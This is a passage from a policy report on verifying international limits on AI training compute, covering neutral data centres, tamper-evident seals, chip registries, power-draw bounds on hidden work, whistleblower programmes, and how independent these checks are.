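Rivals that can't agree on a secure chip may still be able to agree on a shared data centre. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral one, probably in a third country, that both sides would inspect during construction and then guard together. Nothing would go in or out unless both sides agreed.

The operator's own data centre would produce fingerprints of its work, using either trusted execution environments or devices in the network. The operator would later encrypt the underlying data and send it to the neutral site. Computers there would check it against the fingerprints, run the verifier's secret tests on it, release only the verdict and delete everything.

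Guards from both sides make up for much of the security that chips lack. The 2025 attacks on secure chips require someone to open a server and attach a device, which is difficult while the other side's guards are watching. A hardware trojan could still falsify a verification result, but it would have trouble getting secrets out of an air-gapped building.

The air gap prevents cameras and sensors inside the site from reporting to anyone outside. Harack and colleagues have no full solution, but they suggest that something as simple as a flag visible from a distance might be enough to communicate the verdict.

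The host country could also seize the site by force. Each side might therefore keep the right to wipe or destroy the computers' memory without asking the other.

A site that only does audits could be small. Harack and colleagues also consider moving a large share of each country's AI chips to neutral sites, so that a state leaving the agreement would lose its chips. This would give states a strong incentive to stay, but the United States and China seem very unlikely to send their best chips abroad while they regard AI as central to their security.

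Harack and colleagues suggest data centres in shipping containers for armed forces, which don't want to reveal where their computers are. Inspectors would check and seal a container, and the owner could then take it anywhere as long as it kept sending proof that the seal was intact. However, a verifier could set off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and work out the container's location from when its sensors reacted.

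Repairs are a problem for any sealed equipment because an inspector has to watch the technician break the seal. At the failure rate that Cankaya and colleagues estimate, the 30,000-chip site would have about 14 faults a day, each of which could require such a repair. The operator could instead install spare chips from the start and leave broken ones in place.

### How ready the hardware is

Ansari lists 20 mechanisms that states could use to monitor, verify or enforce limits on computing, and sorts them into four levels of readiness. Some appear at more than one level because a simple version exists but a version fit for a treaty doesn't.

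| Readiness | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Products or working prototypes exist | On-site inspections, cloud companies' billing records, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | A register of chips, attestation with today's commercial chips |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but with no working prototype | FlexHEG, counting operations on the chip, proof of how a model was trained, attestation that can withstand a state |
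| Speculative | An idea with no clear route to a product | Chips that start a large training run only if several governments sign |

Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are among the least mature. Of the six he names as the core of treaty verification, four still require research: counting operations on the chip, proof of training, FlexHEG and off-switches built into chips. The other two are on-site inspections and supply-chain controls, which states could largely begin now.

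Ansari worries that on-chip mechanisms may arrive too late. He cites an estimate that they need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to spread, so work that began in April 2026 would finish between late 2031 and 2034. Governments could require changes to the most advanced chips because a few companies in a few countries now make all of them. His pessimistic estimate is that this concentration will have eroded by about 2032.

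Ansari's finding is less discouraging than it sounds, because the list leaves out network taps. Harack and colleagues think engineers could build and install devices outside the chip after perhaps only several months of focused work. Ansari also says the ratings are his own judgement, based on published work, and that chip makers or intelligence agencies may be further ahead.

He divides attackers into three tiers:

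- **Companies** avoiding licence fees or reporting rules mostly attack software. Secure boot and signed firmware can stop most of them.
- **Well-funded groups outside government** can also attack hardware, for example by measuring a chip's power use to discover its key.
- **States** have laboratories that can open a chip and rewire it. Doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical, so Ansari worries more about a trojan that reaches a whole production run.

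TEE.fail suggests that these tiers separate attackers too sharply. The equipment costs less than $1,000, so even a small company could attempt the kind of physical attack that Ansari expects from better-funded groups.

### When a broken seal is enough

Ansari concludes that hardware under a treaty doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as it makes cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and other private groups, and leaves evidence if a state attacks its own chips. IAEA seals also work by leaving evidence of tampering.

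Petrie and Aarne distinguish between verifying past work and enforcing promises about future use. If the verifier only wants a truthful record of past work, tamper-evident enclosures are sufficient, because a broken one shows that the record is unreliable. If the agreement relies on a promise about future use, the enclosure must also disable the chip before anyone can get round the rules. Otherwise a state could openly tear off the seals whenever it wanted to break the promise and keep using the chips.

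How soon someone sees the evidence also matters. Suppose inspectors check the seals every 90 days. An operator that broke them to start the hypothetical training run from scratch would need 116 days, so the next inspection would come before the run was finished. An operator that had already trained a model up to the cap would need only 19 more days, and could finish before the inspectors returned. Sensors that report a broken seal immediately would help, but in the second case other states would still have only 19 days to respond.

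Tamper evidence comes too late to contain model weights. Inspectors may find the broken seal and even prove who broke it, but by then the weights have left the facility.

An enclosure that erases its keys when somebody breaks in gives much better protection, because the weights stay encrypted. But an attacker can try again on another chip. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failure destroys a $40,000 chip. After 69 attempts, the attacker has an even chance of having succeeded, at a cost of about $2.8 million, which is very little for a state. The dead chips would be evidence, but an operator that already has 14 faults a day could spread the attempts over several weeks and blame the dead chips on ordinary breakdowns. Inspectors would have to examine every chip that failed.

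An enclosure that destroys chips also creates political difficulties, because any fault ruins expensive equipment and a government will worry that a rival could set it off on purpose. According to an earlier FlexHEG study that Ansari cites, fully automatic enforcement on the chip is unlikely to be feasible, partly because states would see it as violating their sovereignty.

### How many years away

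The Oxford report by Harack and colleagues is among the more optimistic assessments. It concludes that states cannot yet verify rules about the work done in data centres, but probably could within a few years if they made a serious effort. Its summary table assumes five years. Several parts of the plan depend on the neutral data centre, whose security problems, the report acknowledges, have no publicly known robust solution. The report says construction could plausibly start immediately, but that the idea may prove infeasible.

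Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart were more doubtful in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (November 2024). They called computing infrastructure that both rivals trust "a tall order" and warned that existing AI chips might not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. They thought the vast majority of the mechanisms they reviewed needed years of research before use. They were more hopeful about one version of FlexHEG, which they thought engineers could design and test in less than two years and then add to existing chips.

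The two reports disagree less than these conclusions suggest. Scher also co-wrote the Oxford report, although its authors don't all endorse every claim. According to both reports, verification will take years of work and considerable political will. Scher and Thiergart also think that access can often substitute for technology, so states that let inspectors into their data centres could start with much simpler equipment.

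The attacks of autumn 2025 came after both reports and support Scher and Thiergart's warning about existing chips. They mainly weaken the Oxford report's quickest option, which uses the trusted execution environments already on the market. Its other option, fingerprinting traffic with new network devices, is largely unaffected. States could still use existing chips inside a jointly guarded building, where an attacker would struggle to get time alone with a server. But nobody has built such a site, and the Oxford report's timeline of a few years starts only when governments commit to the work.

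## Power measurement, chip counts and human sources as independent checks

If an operator fools both the devices on its network cables and the security features in its chips, a verifier can still use other evidence. The operator's computers draw power, the factory that made the chips kept records, and some of the staff know what they are working on. However, some of this evidence depends more on the digital records than it first appears to.

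### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues sort the possible evidence into six layers. In their scheme, any one layer, if complete, could verify an agreement on its own, for both declared and undeclared chips.

| Layer | What it observes | What exists now | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Code and data on the chip | Commercial versions | Researchers have repeatedly broken such features, and owners can't easily replace millions of chips |
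| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Commercial taps, but none that two rival states can both check | The strongest version needs redesigned equipment beside the chips |
| Analogue sensors | Power draw, heat or radio emissions | Ordinary meters, but no finished method for reading them | Imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff choose to report | Long-standing programmes in other fields | A few loyal accomplices may all keep quiet |
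| Interviews | What staff give away under questioning | Long-standing practice in arms control | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Reports from spies, intercepted messages, hacked files | In daily use | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

Baker and colleagues think an operator could probably evade the first three layers until researchers make substantial progress on them. The other three could be ready much sooner because they need little new technology, but nobody knows how reliable they would be. RAND released the scheme as a working paper before formal peer review.

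The paper also lists 15 weaker methods, such as financial audits, satellite images, and inspections during construction to confirm that a building has no hidden rooms. Baker and colleagues treat these as supplements because an operator could clearly evade them or because they cover too little. These methods can still be useful, since evading one may involve suppliers or builders who later reveal it.

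### The limits of a power meter

Every operation on a chip uses energy, so hidden work should increase a data centre's power draw. A meter on the supply cable doesn't rely on the operator's chips or software, and engineers could fit one to an existing data centre. But the energy per operation varies with the kind of calculation, the data and the chip's settings, all of which the operator controls.

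Counting hours has a similar problem. The verifier can use a meter to record how long each chip was active, then work out how long the declared work should have taken. Suppose a chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory, and the verifier believes that skilled engineers could reach half of that. An honest operator that reaches only 40% can account for just 80% of its chip time. The verifier can't tell whether the other 20% was spent on forbidden work or lost because the engineers were less skilled. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help such operators run their work more efficiently, which would narrow the gap.

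Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a power reading can rule out. They gave the verifier a perfect meter and assumed that the declared work really ran. The chip's total energy use is then

(energy per declared operation × declared operations) + (energy per hidden operation × hidden operations) + overhead,

where overhead is the energy the machine uses for everything else. The verifier sees only the total. It has to accept any total that honest work could explain, including honest work of the most energy-hungry kind on a machine with high overhead. If the declared work actually used less energy than that, hidden work could account for the difference. The most hidden operations that could fit are therefore

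[(highest − lowest energy per declared operation) × declared operations + uncertainty in the overhead] ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation.

Hidden work also needs time on the chip. If declared work uses a share h of the chip's capacity, only 1 − h is left. More declared work makes it easier to conceal the energy used by hidden work but leaves less chip time for it, and the smaller of these two limits determines how much hidden work is possible.

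### Testing the bound

Kimpson and colleagues measured these quantities on an Nvidia A100, an AI chip released in 2020. They ran one standard calculation in 60 variations, changing the number format (how precisely the chip stores each number), the data, and the data's location in memory. The energy per operation ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Most of this 25-fold spread came from the number format, but even within one common format the highest value was twice the lowest. When idle, the chip drew between 63 and 96 watts, depending on what it had just been doing.

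They then added known amounts of extra work to a fixed ten-second period to find the lowest energy cost of a hidden operation. With the results for the common format, the two limits, as multiples of the chip's capacity, are roughly

energy limit: 2.13h + 0.26,

time limit: 2 × (1 − h).

The time limit contains a 2 because hidden work in a simpler number format can run twice as fast. The two limits meet at h = 0.42, where both equal about 1.16. In the worst case, then, the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to about 116% of what the chip could do in the declared format.

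The 116% figure assumes that everything favours the cheat at the same moment, so a real schedule may not be able to reach it. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also ran pairs of jobs, one honest and one with hidden work, that used the same total energy. The hidden work reached 41% of the chip's capacity without raising total energy use above what honest work could explain. The true worst case for this chip lies somewhere between 41% and 116%.

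The verifier can do much better if it knows more than the total energy.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Most hidden work it can't exclude, as a share of the chip's capacity |
|---|---|
| The total energy and the number format of the declared work | 116% |
| Also the energy cost of the declared work, measured by repeating it | 34% |
| Also that hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as two pieces of a real language model did in tests | 7.1% |
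| Also that the chip stayed in use throughout | 5.9% |

The second row is hard to reach because the verifier must know the chip's clock speed to repeat the work fairly, and a power meter can't show it. Kimpson and colleagues say no method for checking clock speed is ready to use, and without one the limit stays at about 100%. An antenna beside the rack might work, but they didn't test this. Most of the final 5.9% comes from uncertainty about overhead, and a trusted sensor that measured overhead directly would cut the limit to about 3%.

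If the 5.9% limit applied to every chip at the 30,000-chip site, and each had a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, the operator could hide as much work as about 1,800 chips do at top speed. At that rate, the hypothetical training run would take a little over two years. The meters would therefore be a useful check on a cap, but not on a ban on running even one copy of a forbidden model.

Kimpson and colleagues don't claim that their limit applies to a whole site. They haven't worked out how the result would change with the many ways an operator could divide work among thousands of chips. They tested only one model of chip, although three more chips of that model gave figures within 2–3%. They measured energy with a meter built into the chip. An external meter would also measure the energy used by cooling and power conversion, which would increase the uncertainty.

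The assumption that the declared work ran matters even more here. A verifier would normally confirm it through audits based on the records from the cables. If the operator can forge those records, it may have skipped the declared work and used the power for something else. Power measurement is therefore useful as a second check when the records are honest, but it is a poor replacement for them.

### Registries and spot checks

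A chip registry lists each AI chip's serial number, owner and location. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier track random samples of chips from factory to destruction. Inspectors would choose serial numbers and ask to see those chips. If 300 randomly chosen chips are all where the registry lists them, inspectors can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the registered chips are missing. Nobody can copy a chip, so this would be one of the more reliable checks if the markings were hard to forge.

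New chips are easier to count than existing ones. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits, so the verifier could record chips before they reach any customer.

Chips already in use are harder to register because someone has to trace where they went. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose starting with several years of sales records from chip makers and server makers. Foreign inspectors could check samples of those records, which would expose fewer commercial secrets than handing over all of them.

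*How to Catch a GPU* reports that the research group Epoch AI had used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. According to the review, further work could probably trace many of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. At the speed in the earlier examples, a million chips in one place could finish the invented training run in three and a half days. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a figure of 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, so a million chips would need more than a gigawatt and would be hard to hide together. They are much more likely to be spread among many smaller owners.

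Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI had traced only about 15% of the 20.2 million to specific buildings, although it was looking just for large sites. Governments that could demand records and send inspectors should do much better.

### People who might talk

Large AI projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Suppose that 287 people knew about a violation and each had a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report would be

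1 − 0.99²⁸⁷ ≈ 94%.

If only 20 people knew, the chance would be 18%, and a government could choose those 20 for their loyalty. Fear also affects everyone at once, so the individual chances are not really independent.

Whistleblowing works well in some fields. According to Baker and colleagues, tips contributed to roughly $2 billion or more in fines by the American securities regulator in 2023. But those whistleblowers had the government's support, while an engineer who reports a secret state project to a foreign inspector may go to prison for treason. The Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff after signing a treaty that banned such weapons, and Western governments learned its full scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

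Baker and colleagues propose making reporting safer by having staff at the monitored companies regularly visit an office that the verifier controls. All visits would last the same length of time, so the operator couldn't tell who had reported something. Both sides would agree on the questions in advance, which would stop the verifier from collecting trade secrets. Whistleblowers could receive money and asylum, but rewards should depend on independent confirmation because they also encourage false claims.

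Interviews can catch violations even when nobody wants to report one. An engineer who knows nothing about a secret project may notice that the operator has misdescribed her work. If the declaration says that her cluster spent March answering customers' questions but she remembers it training a model, the verifier has found a discrepancy. People who know about the project could lie. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could easily abuse them.

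As AI takes over more engineering, fewer people may need to know about a violation. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of training AI engineers to refuse forbidden work and report it. The operator could undo this training, but that would again require people who might talk.

National intelligence doesn't need the other side's cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national agencies, not from its own inspectors. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, states could use human sources to look for secret AI projects in less than a year. But a government may not want to reveal how it knows something, and other governments may not believe it if it keeps its source secret.

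Estimates of hidden stockpiles are also rough. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a post on an online forum, puts the median error in past intelligence estimates of covert assets at about 15%. Chips would probably be easier to count than missiles, according to the post, but it would still be hard to tell whether China had moved 5% of its compute to secret data centres.

Human sources also protect the technical checks. An operator that wanted to build a secret weakness into a chip would need help from specialists in hardware security. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has only about 100 to 200 such specialists, including graduate students. Changing the design of an existing chip also normally requires several layers of approval. The people involved would be potential witnesses, even if they knew nothing about the AI project.

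### Undeclared sites

Monitoring secured sites does not help a verifier find sites it doesn't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that satellite images reliably reveal data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Large sites need distinctive cooling equipment, but smaller ones can look like ordinary commercial buildings. In the analysis behind this figure, a program that searched images found every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level.

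This is only one analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the figure is based on the assumption that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. Electricity records can help because data centres draw steady power day and night, though so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. Scher and colleagues add that governments can share electricity data more readily than most intelligence.

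*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) found that a hidden underwater site could in principle support a large training run, but only under demanding conditions, and that a site on land would be easier to hide. A verifier should therefore probably spend most of its effort on land.

Failing to detect a site with 10,000 chips matters more when the agreement sets a lower limit on training. Such a site would need almost a year for the hypothetical training run, which gives whistleblowers and spies some time to expose it. If the agreement banned training above 10²⁴ operations, the same site could pass the limit in three days, and a site with 100 chips could pass it in under ten months. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that as limits fall, finding hidden chips becomes unworkable before the other parts of enforcement do. Limits will probably have to fall as training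 methods improve.

### Many small clusters

Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

At the speed in the earlier examples, 16 chips could do 10²² operations in 18 days but would need almost five years for 10²⁴. A single exempt cluster therefore poses little threat, but an evader might link many of them over the internet. The draft already prohibited this, although inspectors who found one small cluster might not realise it was part of a larger network.

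MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes a memory limit that would close part of this gap. A cluster would also have to register if its chips had more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that this would nearly double an evader's costs and force it to use five times as many clusters. The estimate comes from a simulation that extends published experiments to scales nobody has tried, so the exact figures could easily be wrong.

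Having more clusters makes exposure more likely. MIRI expects that an illegal network would need tens of thousands of them, each visited by technicians. If there were 20,000 and each had a one in 10,000 chance per year of being reported, the chance of at least one report in a year would be about 86%. One report could be enough to start an investigation, but inspectors would still have to find the other clusters. MIRI also relies on surprise inspections, which might find evidence connecting one cluster to the rest.

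Governments could also restrict the connections between servers, in the hope of stopping training without disturbing normal use, because ordinary training needs far more traffic between chips than running a finished model does. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* finds that this might barely slow reinforcement learning, which consists mostly of running the model. The risk of forbidden training is greater if a developer also has undeclared chips, because the hidden and declared sites could each do part of the work.

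The post's author would trust such restrictions only with stricter checks, for example one that accounted for more than 95% of the computing on declared chips. Power measurement alone would not meet that standard. Even with every favourable assumption, the limit found by Kimpson and colleagues leaves 5.9% unexplained, or about 3% if a trusted sensor also reports the overhead. The author guesses that strict checks could delay developers by at least a year. The post began as private notes written after about a week of research. According to a later addition, some of the stricter checks are probably workable at short notice.

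Because sites can be combined, the verifier also can't judge each one separately. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each kind of violation at about half of what the agreement can tolerate, so that two violations just below it would not add up to a serious one.

### How independent the checks are

Suppose that three checks each have a 60% chance of catching a violation. If they are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.4³, or 6.4%, so together they catch about 94%. Now suppose that in 20% of cases one shared flaw disables all three. The combined chance falls to

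0.8 × (1 − 0.4³) ≈ 75%.

Adding another check helps much more if the flaw doesn't affect it.

| Checks in use | Chance of catching the violation |
|---|---|
| Three at 60%, with the shared flaw | 75% |
| A fourth at 60%, with the same flaw | 78% |
| A fourth at only 30%, unaffected by the flaw | 82% |
| A fourth at 60%, unaffected by the flaw | 90% |

A mediocre check of a different kind is worth more than a good one that fails when the others do. Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely independent". If each layer caught 60% of violations and all six were fully independent, together they would catch 99.6%.

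The three technical layers are only partly independent. Taps and sensors both send data to computers that the verifier has to trust, so a flaw in those computers could compromise both. All the equipment also sits in a building that the operator controls, where one well-placed team might tamper with several devices. The power calculation needs proof that the declared work ran, which may come from the taps.

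A project with a handful of loyal, closely watched staff could defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews, and it would also be a difficult target for spies. Intelligence agencies have other sources, such as intercepted messages and satellite images, so a small team doesn't defeat them completely. Intelligence gathering is also the only check that could continue at full strength if the host government expelled the inspectors. The other checks would stop or become much weaker, although everyone would at least know about the expulsion.

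The six layers therefore probably behave more like three: equipment at the site, staff who speak to the verifier, and national intelligence. If each group caught 60% of violations and the groups were independent, together they would catch the 94% in the first calculation. But nobody has measured these detection rates, and all three could be much lower for a small undeclared site. States could learn more by comparing the layers in trials before relying on them. For example, one team could try to hide work at a pilot site while separate teams look for it using only meters, only records or only interviews.
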